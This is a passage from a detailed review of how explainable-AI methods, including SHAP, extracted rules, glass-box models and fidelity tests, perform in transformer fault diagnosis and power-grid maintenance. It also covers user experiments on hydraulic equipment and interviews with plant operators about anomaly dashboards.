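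Calculating v(S) is also difficult because most models cannot run with a gas missing. The software usually fills the gap with values from other transformers and averages the predictions. But the gases tend to rise together. *Characterizing the Moderate-Class Diagnostic Bottleneck in ML-Based Transformer Defect Diagnosis* (Udeh, Pirker and Prossegger, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between methane and ethylene in Austrian oil samples. Combining one transformer's high ethylene with another's low methane can therefore create a mixture that no real transformer would contain, and the contributions then depend partly on how the model responds to such mixtures. Developers can restrict the calculation to realistic mixtures, but methane may then get credit for a prediction that the model made from the ethylene level.

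### Reading rules from a model

Engineers wrote the rules in the ratio methods themselves, but a decision tree can produce similar rules from data. Each branch compares one input with a threshold, so the path from the top of the tree to a prediction is a list of conditions. One path might be "if acetylene is above 35 ppm and ethylene is above 50 ppm, then arcing".

A small decision tree is easy to read, but more accurate models often combine hundreds of trees. In *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko extracted every path from a 100-tree model that classified the movements of fishing vessels. This produced 9,939 distinct rules, 113 of which contradicted others by predicting a different movement under identical conditions. The researchers removed these and any rules already covered by a more general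 one. They still had 8,956 after also removing rules that were right less than half the time or conflicted with expert knowledge.

Removing implausible rules from a list makes it more convincing but can make it less faithful to the model. If the full model still makes the predictions, an engineer who reads the shorter list will not see the rules she would have objected to. She most needs to know about those rules because they may cause some of the model's errors.

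Some black-box models contain no trees, but developers can still run such a model on many oil samples, record its predictions and train a small tree to imitate them. The small tree learns from the model's predictions rather than from inspections, so if it imitates the model well, it will also reproduce the model's mistakes. Other methods look for a single rule that holds for cases similar to the one being explained.

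Coverage measures how widely a rule applies, and precision measures how often its conclusion holds when it does apply:

coverage = cases that meet the conditions ÷ all cases

precision = cases that meet the conditions and have the stated outcome ÷ cases that meet the conditions

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 oil samples meet the conditions of the arcing rule above, and that the model predicts arcing for 36 of them. The rule then has a coverage of 4% and a precision of 90% against the model's predictions. If inspectors find arcing in only 28 of the 40 transformers, the rule's precision against real faults is 70%. An engineer deciding how far to believe the rule should use the 70% figure, because the 90% figure shows only how well the rule describes the model. Developers who report a rule's precision should therefore say which one they mean.

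Adding conditions can raise a rule's precision, but it usually lowers its coverage. A very precise rule may apply to so few transformers that engineers can learn little from it about the next alert. Rules also don't show how close a reading was to the threshold. Readings of 36 and 360 ppm both satisfy "above 35", although an engineer would treat them very differently. SHAP would probably show a difference between those readings, but it would not give the threshold. Researchers have used a maintenance experiment to test whether weights or rules help people more.

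### Models that engineers can read directly

A third approach is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Fault Diagnosis of Oil-Immersed Transformers*, call theirs a glass-box model. It adds up a separate function for each gas, along with terms for the joint effect of some gases:

score = starting value + f(acetylene) + g(hydrogen) + … + h(acetylene, hydrogen) + …

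An engineer can plot each single-gas function, known as a shape function, as a curve. The curve for acetylene might be flat up to a few ppm and then rise steeply, showing both how much acetylene matters and the concentration at which it starts to matter. New York's manhole score was a simpler model of the same kind, in which every curve was a straight line and there were no joint terms.

In the invented example, a glass-box model that added probabilities directly could reach 0.80 by starting at 0.10 and adding 0.40 for acetylene, 0.20 for hydrogen and 0.10 for having both. SHAP splits that last 0.10 equally between the two gases, giving 0.45 for acetylene and 0.25 for hydrogen. With the glass-box model, an engineer can see that having both gases adds to the probability beyond what each contributes separately.

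These terms are the model's calculation, so they represent it faithfully. Liao and colleagues report that their model also outperformed the models they compared it with. If a utility found the same on its own transformers, it would have little reason to use a black box and explain it with SHAP. Glass-box models still need careful interpretation. Seven gases form 21 possible pairs, so a model that included them all would have too many terms for an engineer to check. And because methane and ethylene rise together, two versions of the model could give weight to different gases and make almost the same predictions.

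### Testing whether explanations match the model

Researchers have to test whether explanations of black-box models are faithful. Bosso, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Power Grid Fault Detection* for a model that locates short circuits. The model, a graph neural network, represents the grid as points joined by lines and passes information between neighbouring points. The researchers simulated tens of thousands of faults on each of three standard test grids, with 24 to more than 180 possible fault locations. The model predicted the fault's location from voltage readings, and each explanation highlighted the ten connections that supposedly mattered most.

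They then tested the explanations in two ways. If the highlighted part is necessary, removing it should change the prediction. If it is sufficient, the model should make the same prediction from that part alone. The scores are:

fidelity+ = 1 − share of predictions that stay the same without the highlighted part

fidelity− = 1 − share of predictions that stay the same with only the highlighted part

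A good explanation has a fidelity+ near 1 and a fidelity− near 0. For example, if removing the highlighted parts changes 80 of 100 predictions, fidelity+ is 0.80. If the highlighted parts alone reproduce 60 of 100, fidelity− is 0.40. Bosso and colleagues also combine the two into one score, the harmonic mean of fidelity+ and (1 − fidelity−), which is about 0.69 in this example. The harmonic mean is low if either value is low, so a method has to do well on both tests to score well.

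The researchers used random highlighting of parts of the grid as a baseline. On the smallest grid, four of the five methods based on gradients (how sensitive the output is to each input) did no better than the random baseline. The exception was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the sensitivity as the inputs move from a neutral starting point to their actual values. It did best on the smallest and middle-sized grids. On the two larger grids, the methods were generally worse at finding parts sufficient for the prediction.

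Two other methods, GNNExplainer and GraphMask, were fairly good on the smallest grid at finding sufficient parts but had the lowest scores for finding necessary ones. This could happen if several parts of a grid carry similar information, since the model could lose one and use another. The tests are also imperfect, because a grid with most of its connections deleted is unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone.

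An engineer cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it. Every method can produce a map of the grid with some lines in red, and if those lines are near the predicted fault, the map will look reasonable even when the model relied on something else. A utility that wants to show such maps to its operators should first run these faithfulness tests on its own model, with random highlighting for comparison.

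In *Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment*, Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether an explanation matches the model from whether the model matches physics. They started with a task where the right answer is known from physics. The equation for the active power at a point on a grid includes the voltages and voltage angles there and at neighbouring points, but not reactive power, the part of the flow that does no useful work. They also added a dummy input of shuffled values, which a faithful explanation method should ignore.

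For a single point on the grid, Integrated Gradients performed well, ranking voltage angle first, giving the dummy feature no importance and highlighting only direct neighbours. Averaged over all points, however, reactive power ranked first, because it was correlated with active power in the data and the model had used that shortcut. According to Sadric and colleagues, the explanation correctly showed that the model had learned a correlation rather than the physics, but an engineer might conclude from such a chart that the explanation was wrong.

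Integrated Gradients and a Shapley-based method were both used to explain a model that predicts whether parts of a grid will keep working through a fault. Both showed that the model relied mainly on whether each point was a load or an inverter, a device that connects sources such as solar panels to the grid. In a further test, component type alone explained about 90% of the variation in stability, while power flows and line properties alone explained about 2%. The explanation was therefore probably accurate, but knowing that a point was at risk because it was an inverter would give an operator little to act on.

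Sadric's team found that all five gradient methods ranked the inputs almost identically, whereas Bosso and colleagues found large differences between the same five. The two teams used different models and tasks, and Sadric's team compared input rankings rather than the connections highlighted for each fault. A method that is faithful for one grid model may not be faithful for another.

Sadric and colleagues also used their model to find counterfactuals, which were lines whose removal would make the weakest point on a grid more stable. Across 150 test grids, the best removals raised that point's predicted stability by about 45% on average. The same model predicted stability before and after each removal, and the researchers did not run the full simulations that could confirm the gains. They present the results as a shortlist for engineers to check, which is a sensible way to treat a counterfactual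 explanation of a transformer alert too.

### Early faults that look normal

Udeh and colleagues show that things can go wrong even when an explanation makes physical sense. They compared nine models on 1,097 oil records from an Austrian company. Experts had labelled 944 of the records as normal, 136 as moderate and 17 as faulty. The moderate group matters most for predictive maintenance because these transformers have begun to deteriorate but there is still time to act.

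SHAP showed that the models relied on ethylene, methane, hydrogen and the rate at which acetylene formed, as an engineer would expect, although the paper's text ranks ethylene first and its table ranks acetylene first. Yet XGBoost, a version of gradient boosting and the best model by the study's main measure, classified 20 of the 24 moderate cases in the validation data as normal. Five of the other eight models also classified at least half of the moderate cases as normal. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, identified 23 of the 24 but performed very poorly overall.

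XGBoost's exact miss rate is uncertain. In cross-validation, which repeats the test on different portions of the data, its F1 score for moderate cases was 0.684. F1 combines the share of moderate cases a model finds with the share of its "moderate" labels that are correct. A model that finds only four of 24 moderate cases cannot score above 0.29, so XGBoost must have done much better in cross-validation. Its overall accuracy of 91.4% is weak evidence of how well it detects early faults, since labeling every transformer normal would be 86.1% accurate.

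The moderate cases were hard because both their gas levels and their SHAP values overlapped with those of healthy transformers. Suppose an engineer asks why the model classified a deteriorating transformer as normal. The chart shows low ethylene and low methane, which accurately explains the model's output and is consistent with the physics. If she uses this explanation to judge the diagnosis, she will probably accept it even though it is wrong.

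Chan and colleagues describe two similar cases. Their best model classified two transformers as healthy, but later inspections found that both had been overheating. All five gases were below the detection thresholds in both transformers, and the Duval triangle method also missed the faults. Chan and colleagues suggest the faults may have been at an early stage when the crews took the samples.

Showing the model's uncertainty might help with some early faults. In the Austrian data, predictions for moderate cases were more uncertain on average than those for normal ones. But XGBoost gave the moderate cases it missed an average probability of only 0.12 of being moderate, similar to what it gave transformers that were normal. Udeh and colleagues recommend combining the gas readings with trends over time, other data and expert review. An engineer who knows that a transformer's ethylene has doubled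 since last year, or that it has been running hot, could correct the model with information that a better chart of the same gas readings would not provide.

### Whether anyone measured engineers' confidence

Chan and colleagues write in their abstract that feature importance "supported user confidence", but they did not measure anyone's confidence, and the paper describes no survey, interview or experiment with engineers. In their conclusion, they say only that the analysis could help to build trust. They also acknowledge that they did not explain individual diagnoses.

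Their field trial did not involve decisions either. The researchers ran the model on gas readings from TR-2 and three other transformers that had already failed, then compared its predictions with what investigators had found. They report that all four predictions were correct. The Duval triangle also got all four right, so the trial gives no reason to prefer the model.

Even the score of four out of four is in some doubt. The results table lists TR-2 as a high-energy discharge and TR-3 as a low-energy one, as the model predicted. The description of the damage reverses them, which would mean the model got the severity of both discharges wrong. The methane-to-hydrogen ratios, 0.73 for TR-2 and 0.13 for TR-3, fit the table better, but they don't establish what the investigators found.

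Similar claims are common in this literature. Bosso and colleagues write that their explanations make fault location more trustworthy, and Udeh and colleagues include SHAP partly to ensure trustworthiness, but neither team tested this with users. Their evidence is about how the models behave, which is useful to know before showing explanations to engineers. It does not establish whether explanations would make engineers trust the models more, or whether that added trust would be justified.

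The 639 transformer records that Chan and colleagues used would suit such an experiment because their outcomes are known. Researchers could ask engineers to diagnose a sample of these transformers from the gas readings, show them the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and let them revise their answers. The best model was wrong on 12 of its 64 test cases, so engineers would see enough incorrect advice for researchers to measure overreliance as well as underuse.

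## Maintenance experiments with feature weights, rules and other explanations

Researchers have run an experiment on hydraulic equipment of the kind that transformer diagnosis lacks. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency (i.e., seeing-into)*, asked engineering students to judge the condition of valves, pumps and coolers with a computer's help. The screen showed feature importance, if-then rules, both or neither. None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference to the students' decisions, trust, workload or speed. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, and the students had learned a way to find the right answer without an explanation. Two later experiments on hydraulic maintenance, with 24 participants each, found some benefits from other kinds of explanation.

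### The task and the screen

The 24 participants in the 2021 experiment were undergraduate and graduate chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto who had taken courses in process engineering and statistics. Ten had worked in process operations, for an average of just under two years. They probably knew more about machinery than the online participants in many experiments on explanations, but no real equipment depended on their answers. They earned $15 an hour and could win another $25 in a draw, and the paper mentions no reward for accuracy.

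The decision aid, ARDAS, reported whether a component was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. The researchers started from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It had 68 inputs and thousands of trees, too many for a participant to follow, so they chose five influential inputs for each component. They then worked out the verdicts and weights themselves, guided by thresholds from the trees, but participants saw what looked like a live machine-learning system. One advantage is that the explanations should have matched the calculation behind each verdict, unlike many that Bosso and colleagues tested on grid models.

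The screen showed a diagram of the hydraulic system with its 17 sensors. Participants could open graphs of the last 12 hours for up to three sensors at a time, and selecting a fourth sensor replaced the graph opened first. A table gave the threshold for each input and the probabilities of the three states. The aid's verdict was visible in every trial.

The researchers added the explanations to this screen. Feature weights, their name for feature importance, appeared as a chart of the five inputs that most influenced the verdict. The weights added up to 1. The if-then rules included only inputs with a weight of at least 0.2.

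Each participant judged 12 components with each of the four displays, and the order of the displays varied between participants. The aid was wrong in two of every 12 trials, so it was right in 40 of the 48. The experiment took about four and a half hours over two days, including training and questionnaires, which is less than six minutes per component.

### Finding the answer with and without an explanation

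Participants watched a training video and practised on three components. The researchers taught them to read the current value of each of the five approved inputs, compare it with its threshold to find the probability of each state, and then average the five probabilities for each state. The state with the highest average was the answer the imaginary company wanted. Participants could use the aid's reasons as they saw fit.

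The aid made two kinds of error, each in four trials. In one, it used an input that was not among the company's five. In the other, it used the right inputs but gave one of them too much weight. The weighting errors involved two efficiency readings, which are noisy because the system calculates them from several sensors. Under the company's rule, an efficiency reading within 0.5% of its threshold should have the lowest weight of the five inputs.

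An invented example shows how a participant could catch a weighting error. The cooler's efficiency reading is almost exactly on its threshold, so it should count least, but the aid has given it a weight of 0.6:

| Input | Aid's weight | Normal | Minor malfunction | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling efficiency | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Oil temperature | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Tank temperature | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
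| Flow rate | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Pressure | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| **Plain average** | | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| **Aid's weighted average** | | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The aid reports that the cooler is normal, because it relies mostly on the one reading that suggests so. A participant who follows her training takes the unweighted average, gets a minor malfunction, and rejects the aid's verdict without needing an explanation. A participant with the weight chart can quickly see that cooling efficiency dominates. One with the rule sees only cooling efficiency mentioned, since every other weight is below 0.2, and this should also make her suspicious.

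The chart would always show an unapproved input with one of the five largest weights, but the rule would leave it out if its weight were 0.15. The rule did include the threshold, which a participant with only the chart had to look up in the table. The combined display had both the weights and the thresholds, but it did no better than the weights alone on any measure of the participants' decisions.

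### What the experiment found

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues measured how often participants identified the correct state, accepted the aid's correct verdicts and rejected its wrong ones. They compared each explanation with the plain screen using odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. If a participant accepts correct advice 80% of the time, her odds of accepting it are 80 to 20, or 4. An odds ratio of 1.61 would raise those odds to about 6.4, which corresponds to accepting correct advice about 87% of the time.

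The paper gives a coefficient and a standard error for each comparison, which are enough to calculate a 95% confidence interval:

interval = exp(coefficient ± 1.96 × standard error)

For feature weights and correct advice, the coefficient is 0.47 and the standard error 0.26, so the interval runs from 0.96 to 2.66. The same calculation gives the other intervals:

| Outcome, compared with the plain screen | Feature weights | Rules | Both |
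|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the correct state | 1.52 (0.99 to 2.34) | 0.96 (0.64 to 1.46) | 1.23 (0.80 to 1.90) |
| Used correct advice | 1.61 (0.96 to 2.66) | 0.88 (0.55 to 1.42) | 1.19 (0.73 to 1.93) |
| Rejected wrong advice | 1.43 (0.60 to 3.36) | 1.30 (0.55 to 3.07) | 1.43 (0.60 to 3.36) |

Every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is significant at the usual level. Tests of all four displays together also showed no significant differences, with p-values of 0.15 for identifying the state, 0.12 for using correct advice and 0.83 for rejecting wrong advice.

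The table gives an odds ratio of 1.19 for using correct advice with both explanations. The paper prints 0.17, which would mean that the combination sharply reduced the odds of using correct advice. This is almost certainly a misprint, because 0.17 is also the coefficient, and a coefficient of 0.17 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.19.

After each trial, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 5, and after each set of 12 they filled in questionnaires on trust and mental workload. Trust (p = 0.73), workload (p = 0.75) and response time (p = 0.53) did not differ significantly between the displays. The paper also reports no effect on confidence (p = 0.66), but that p-value seems to be another misprint, because the test statistic printed beside it implies a value of about 0.06. Confidence may therefore have differed slightly between the displays, but the paper does not give the averages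 that would show the direction.

The unchanged trust scores may be appropriate, because the aid was right in 10 of 12 trials with every display. A participant whose trust matched the aid's reliability had no reason to trust it more with one display than with another. To test whether explanations improve overall trust calibration, researchers would need to vary the aid's reliability and see whether trust followed it more closely when participants had explanations.

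### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues report "no evidence to corroborate the common belief" that showing the reasons for a verdict improves reliance and performance. That is accurate, but it does not show that explanations have no effect. The uncertainty is greatest for wrong advice, because each participant saw only two errors with each display, giving 48 such decisions per display across the experiment.

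Suppose participants rejected half of the wrong verdicts on the plain screen. Given the published standard error, an explanation would have needed to raise that share to about 77% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. An increase from 50% to 65% would be very valuable to a utility, but an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about seven times in ten.

The estimate for correct advice is more precise because each display had 240 such decisions, but it doesn't rule out effects large enough to matter. If participants used 80% of correct advice on the plain screen, the interval for feature weights would run from 79% to 91%. In the hypothetical utility with 1,000 transformers, staff receive 15 correct alerts a year. Acting on 87% of them instead of 80% would prevent about one more failure a year, saving roughly 198,000.

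A more sensitive comparison is possible because of how the researchers designed the experiment. Half of all trials included feature weights, alone or with rules, and the other half did not. Comparing these halves uses the data from all four displays, whereas the paper compares two displays at a time. It does not report such a comparison, but one can approximate it by averaging the effect of adding weights to the plain screen and the effect of adding them to the rules:

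½ × [(0.47 − 0) + (0.17 − (−0.12))] = 0.38

This corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5 for using correct advice. If the estimates for the four displays are independent and about equally precise, the interval runs from roughly 1.0 to 2.1, so the effect is borderline significant. For rejecting wrong advice, the same method gives an odds ratio of 1.2, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.3. Adding rules gives an odds ratio of about 0.8 for using correct advice, so there is no sign that the rules helped people use it.

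These calculations don't make the experiment a success for feature weights, because they are among several comparisons that someone could make after seeing the results, and one of them might easily come out near the edge of significance by chance. Comparing the 1.61 for weights with the 0.88 for rules doesn't establish that weights are better either, since picking the highest and lowest of several results exaggerates the difference between them. Feature weights may have helped people accept correct advice, but the experiment shows very little either way about whether they helped people catch errors.

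### Why explanations had little room to help

The plain screen already showed the thresholds and the probabilities for every input, so the experiment compared a partial explanation with a fuller one. A maintenance engineer who receives only an alert with a risk score has much less information. Adding feature importance to that alert could make a larger difference than it did here, but this experiment did not test that.

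Participants could also check every verdict by calculation. Someone who ignored the verdicts and did every calculation correctly would have identified all 48 states, agreeing with all 40 correct verdicts and rejecting all eight wrong ones, and so earned perfect scores without relying on the aid. Because the verdict was visible from the start, the researchers had no independent first judgement to compare with the final answer, so they couldn't calculate how often advice corrected a mistake, which Schemmer and colleagues did with the fake hotel reviews.

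The explanations might still have been worthwhile if they had saved time. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that explanations reduce the mental effort of a task only if they make it sufficiently easier, and predicts that people will rely less on wrong advice when an explanation is easier to understand. In the hydraulic task, a participant who wanted to follow her training still had to open the graphs, read five values and average the probabilities, because neither the weights nor the rules removed those steps. The unchanged workload and response times fit this account but do not prove it.

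A question at the end of every trial may have narrowed the differences further. The researchers asked participants to rank the sensors behind their answer by influence, to make sure that nobody was choosing at random. This probably encouraged careful checking with all four displays. An engineer at work might accept an alert without opening any graphs, and an explanation could have more influence, good or bad, on an engineer who checks nothing else.

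Rajabiyazdi and colleagues suggest that participants might have benefited more from the explanations if the model had been less restricted. With 68 inputs, nobody could have calculated the answer by hand, so participants would have needed the explanations more. But the researchers would have had trouble deciding what a competent participant should have concluded from them. They simplified the model because participants had to be able to complete the task with every display, including the one without an explanation.

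The experiment's conditions favored explanations, because the aid's mistakes came from flawed reasoning that an explanation could expose, such as an unapproved sensor or an excessive weight. Many real mistakes can't be spotted this way. For the early transformer faults in the Austrian data, even an accurate explanation of the wrong verdict would have looked sensible. If explanations struggle to help people find errors that are visible in the reasons, they are unlikely to do better when the reasons look sound.

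### Normative and contrastive explanations

Later experiments at Toronto tested explanations closer to the way people reason about a fault. A normative explanation compares a case with what is normal or typical, such as the usual range of readings for a worn pump. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one conclusion instead of another, such as why the pump has a minor malfunction and has not failed. SHAP contributions are also contrastive in a sense, because they add up to the difference between a prediction and an average, but an engineer deciding between an inspection and an emergency repair usually has a more specific alternative in mind than an average.

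*Human performance consequences of normative and contrastive explanations* (Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson, 2023) tested both kinds of explanation with 24 participants who used a machine-learning aid to maintain a hydraulic system. According to Gentile, in *Publications*, normative explanations reduced decision time and reported workload. Adding contrastive explanations also made participants better at distinguishing the aid's correct estimates from its incorrect ones. The study measured decisions as well as opinions, and its result is the most encouraging from a maintenance task.

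Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, can separate better discrimination from greater agreement with the aid without asking for a first judgement:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination. Three hypothetical engineers show how it works:

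| Engineer | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 60% | 1.03 |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 75% | 0.97 |
| Informative explanation | 95% | 40% | 1.90 |

The persuasive and informative explanations have the same effect on how often the engineer accepts correct advice. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the engineer with the persuasive explanation makes the right choice in 88% of cases, slightly more than the 85% without an explanation. Her accuracy rises only because she accepts more advice, whether right or wrong. A measure such as d′ shows this, provided that she sees enough wrong advice to estimate reliably how often she accepts it.

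Contrastive explanations might improve discrimination because they draw attention to the alternative. A chart that shows why a pump has a minor malfunction may be convincing even if failure is almost as likely. If the explanation must include a reason why the pump has not failed, a weak reason should be easier to spot. This account is plausible, but the experiment added contrastive explanations to normative ones, so the benefit could also have come from the combination.

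In 2025, the same three researchers published a follow-up that added counterfactual explanations to the other two kinds, again with 24 participants and the same hydraulic diagnosis task. According to Gentile's summary, the addition reduced false alarms and showed some potential to save time and effort, but these benefits should be treated with caution, and the improvements in reliance were minor. Fewer false alarms would matter more to a utility that is short of crews than to the hypothetical utility with 1,000 transformers, where wasted inspections are cheap.

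These experiments tested different kinds of explanation from the 2021 experiment, which also had 24 participants, and this may be why their results seem to conflict. Feature weights list influences on a prediction, while normative and contrastive explanations relate those influences to a standard or an alternative, which participants may find easier to use. Chance could also account for part of the difference. Significant results from small experiments often overestimate the effect, because a smaller effect would not have reached significance. The follow-up's modest findings are a reason to expect a smaller effect than the 2023 results might suggest.

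The three experiments are also not independent of one another. Jamieson took part in all of them, and they share a university and a type of equipment. They may also share software, since Rajabiyazdi writes that two experiments used the maintenance platform she developed. These similarities make the results easier to compare, but a weakness in the platform or the task could affect all of them. An experiment by another research group on different equipment would add more than a fourth one on the same hydraulic system.

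### From hydraulic components to grid equipment

The Toronto experiments had an industrial purpose. The University of Toronto's project page for Gentile's work, *Human-AI Interaction*, gives predictive maintenance in nuclear plants as an example of a setting where poor decisions about when to rely on AI have serious consequences. It describes understanding how a system reaches its conclusions as a prerequisite for trust and adoption, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about which explanations help, if any do. The 2021 results cast some doubt on whether trust requires this understanding, since participants' trust hardly depended on whether they saw the aid's reasons. But participants had to use the aid, so the results don't show what would persuade a maintenance department to adopt one.

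The hydraulic task most resembles transformer diagnosis when the engineer has a laboratory report. She can calculate the gas ratios or plot the Duval triangle, much as the students averaged their probabilities. If she does this for every transformer, an explanation of the model's diagnosis may add little. An explanation could be more useful for deciding which diagnoses to check by hand, but the experiment did not test this because participants had to judge every component.

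Assessing cables and manholes is less like the hydraulic task. An asset manager comparing a model's risk ratings for two underground cables has no simple formula for the right answer and cannot easily inspect the cables. She would depend more on the explanation, so it could help or mislead her more. Some errors would still resemble the ones the students faced, such as the misleading neutral-cable input in New York. A list of feature weights is good at exposing an unsuitable input, but it is better for developers to remove that input once than for staff to notice it in every alert.

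The aid's error rate also limits how far the results carry over to power grids. The students' aid was wrong in one trial out of six, and they knew exactly what its errors might look like. In the hypothetical transformer programme, seven alerts out of ten are false, so an engineer would doubt each alert much more. A line-fault system might be wrong only once in a hundred cases, and an operator could go weeks without seeing a mistake. People may read explanations carefully when errors are common but stop reading them when errors are rare.

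Control-room operators would also have less time. The students could spend several minutes on one component with nothing else to do, which is closer to how an engineer reviews oil samples. A 2026 driving simulation puts people under more pressure. Each participant drives a vehicle that begins to break down from a preset fault, and uses a random forest's predictions to identify the problem before continuing. The experiment compares no explanation with a graphical one, a text one and a combination of the two. It measures how accurately participants identify faults, how confident and satisfied they are, and how quickly they finish the drive while keeping the vehicle in good condition. Unlike a test with unlimited time, that last measure would penalise an explanation that takes too long to read. A control-room version could measure how long customers stay without power.

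Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, set out to average the results of experiments on many kinds of automation. She identified 46 suitable experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and found little evidence that disclosing information about automation generally improves performance. She had not yet pooled the results on trust or workload, or checked whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Only one of the ten studies she sorted by required skill fell into the highest category, so the review offers little guidance about experienced engineers.

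Her method does raise a useful point about what an average can tell a utility. The effect of an explanation varies from one system to another, so a positive average does not mean that the next system will benefit. A prediction interval estimates the range of effects to expect in a new setting:

prediction interval ≈ average effect ± 2 × √(variance between settings + squared standard error of the average)

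Suppose that explanations improve performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, that the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the standard error of the average is 0.1. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.1 to 0.5, which is entirely above zero. But the 95% prediction interval for the effect in a new setting runs from about −0.7 to 1.3, so explanations could make performance worse at a particular utility. To find out, its managers would have to test the explanation with their own staff and equipment.

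Such a test would need about 190 decisions about wrong advice per display to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct rejections from 50% to 65%, if the decisions varied as much as they did in the hydraulic experiment. That experiment had 48 per display, which was too few. Chan and colleagues' best model misdiagnosed 12 transformers. If each engineer judged six of these with an explanation and the other six without, mixed in with correct diagnoses, 32 engineers would make enough decisions. The researchers might need somewhat more engineers, because they would all be judging the same 12 transformers, and some of those mistakes will be much easier to spot than others.

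## What operators and maintenance experts in power plants and heavy industry say about explanations

The hydraulic experiments used students, but other researchers have shown explanations to people who work in industry, including operators at a German coal plant, control-room operators in copper and paper production, and maintenance staff from Canadian mines. Most of them liked having explanations, and some gave practical reasons, such as knowing where to send a colleague. But many of the copper and paper operators misread feature importance, and most of the mine staff followed a system's suggestions after seeing less information than they said they needed. These studies recorded opinions and observations, and none compared decisions made with and without explanations.

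### How the Boxberg dashboard explains an anomaly

At the Boxberg coal plant in eastern Germany, four or five operators run a 900-megawatt unit from a control room around the clock. When something goes wrong, they may have to check dozens or hundreds of signals on different screens. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (Dix, Koltermann and colleagues) describes a dashboard that the technology company ABB developed with the plant's owner, LEAG, to shorten this search.

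The dashboard uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. The researchers trained it on sensor readings from normal operation, so it reproduces normal patterns closely and abnormal ones less well. The size of the error therefore indicates how unusual a situation is. In a simple version of the calculation:

error for one signal = sum of (actual reading − reproduced reading)² over the period

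anomaly score = sum of the errors for all signals

contribution of one signal = its error ÷ anomaly score

Suppose the errors for a coal mill are 12 for motor current, 5 for outlet temperature, 2 for air flow and 1 for coal feed. The anomaly score is 20, and motor current contributed 60% of it. The dashboard shows these shares in a ring chart, which is its version of feature importance.

This calculation is simpler than SHAP because the score is already the sum of the signals' errors. But the signal with the largest error may not come from the faulty part. An autoencoder uses all the signals together to reproduce each one, so one bad sensor can raise the errors on signals from healthy equipment.

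The autoencoder also provides two other explanations. When an operator selects a signal, a chart compares the actual signal with the autoencoder's reproduction, which approximates how the signal would have looked in normal operation. The dashboard also searches for earlier anomalies with a similar pattern of errors. If a field operator traced one of those anomalies to a clogged coal mill, it is sensible to check the same mill first. Finally, the dashboard lists the control-system alarms that occurred during the anomaly.

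### What the five operators said

In September 2023, the researchers interviewed five Boxberg operators for about 15 minutes each during a training day at a power plant simulator. Some were trainees with a few months' experience, and others had worked at the plant for decades. The group included control-room operators and field operators, who go out to inspect and repair equipment. The interviewees rated each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

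| Part of the dashboard | Operators' response |
|---|---|
| Contributing signals | Highest rating from all five |
| Actual and expected course of a signal | Mostly "absolutely helpful", since their own screens do not show this comparison |
| Related alarms | Useful because it saves searching for them by hand |
| Similar past anomalies | Especially useful when someone has recorded the cause |
| Written notes on an anomaly | Helpful, but different operators might leave conflicting notes |
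| Button to confirm or reject an anomaly | Concern that some colleagues would always reject |

The operators liked the chart of contributing signals because it showed them where to send a field operator. They used feature importance to find a problem in the plant and had little need to know how the autoencoder worked. Utilities could similarly use a line-fault explanation to tell a field crew where to begin.

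The chart could still be useless to new field operators, because it labelled sensors with standard equipment codes that they often can't read, though experienced control-room operators can. The researchers later added a short text summary of each anomaly and a tool that translates the codes.

All five operators agreed that AI should alert them but never intervene by itself. They wanted to decide whether an anomaly was real before anyone acted, and Dix and colleagues designed the explanations to help with that decision. The researchers did not test whether the explanations helped. Nobody used a version of the dashboard without them, and it ran on exported data rather than in the live plant. The researchers had also presented the dashboard to the operators shortly before asking for ratings, which may have discouraged criticism.

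The operators' comments suggest that the main benefit of the explanations may be a shorter search for the fault. Researchers could test this by replaying past faults in the simulator and timing how long operators take to send someone to the right equipment, with and without the explanations.

The concern about the rejection button also applies to grids. Developers may want to retrain a model on the alerts that staff confirm or reject. If a few "chronic dissenters", as the Boxberg operators called them, rejected every alert, the retrained model could stop reporting real faults. A utility should check rejected alerts against inspection results before treating them as false alarms.

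### Why feature importance confused copper and paper operators

The Boxberg study was part of EXPLAIN, an EU-funded project on explanations for industrial AI that ran from 2022 to 2025. Another study in the project, *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson et al., 2024), tested a dashboard with eight control-room operators from a copper mine and six from a pulp mill. Its findings were less favourable to feature importance, which the researchers concluded was not sufficient on its own.

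This study used two forecasting models. One predicted the result of flotation, a process that separates copper minerals from ground rock with air bubbles. The other predicted the Kappa number, a measure of pulp quality. Both were neural networks that produce a weight for each input, and the dashboard displayed these weights in a matrix. Operators could also open graphs of individual sensors and see how accurate past forecasts had been.

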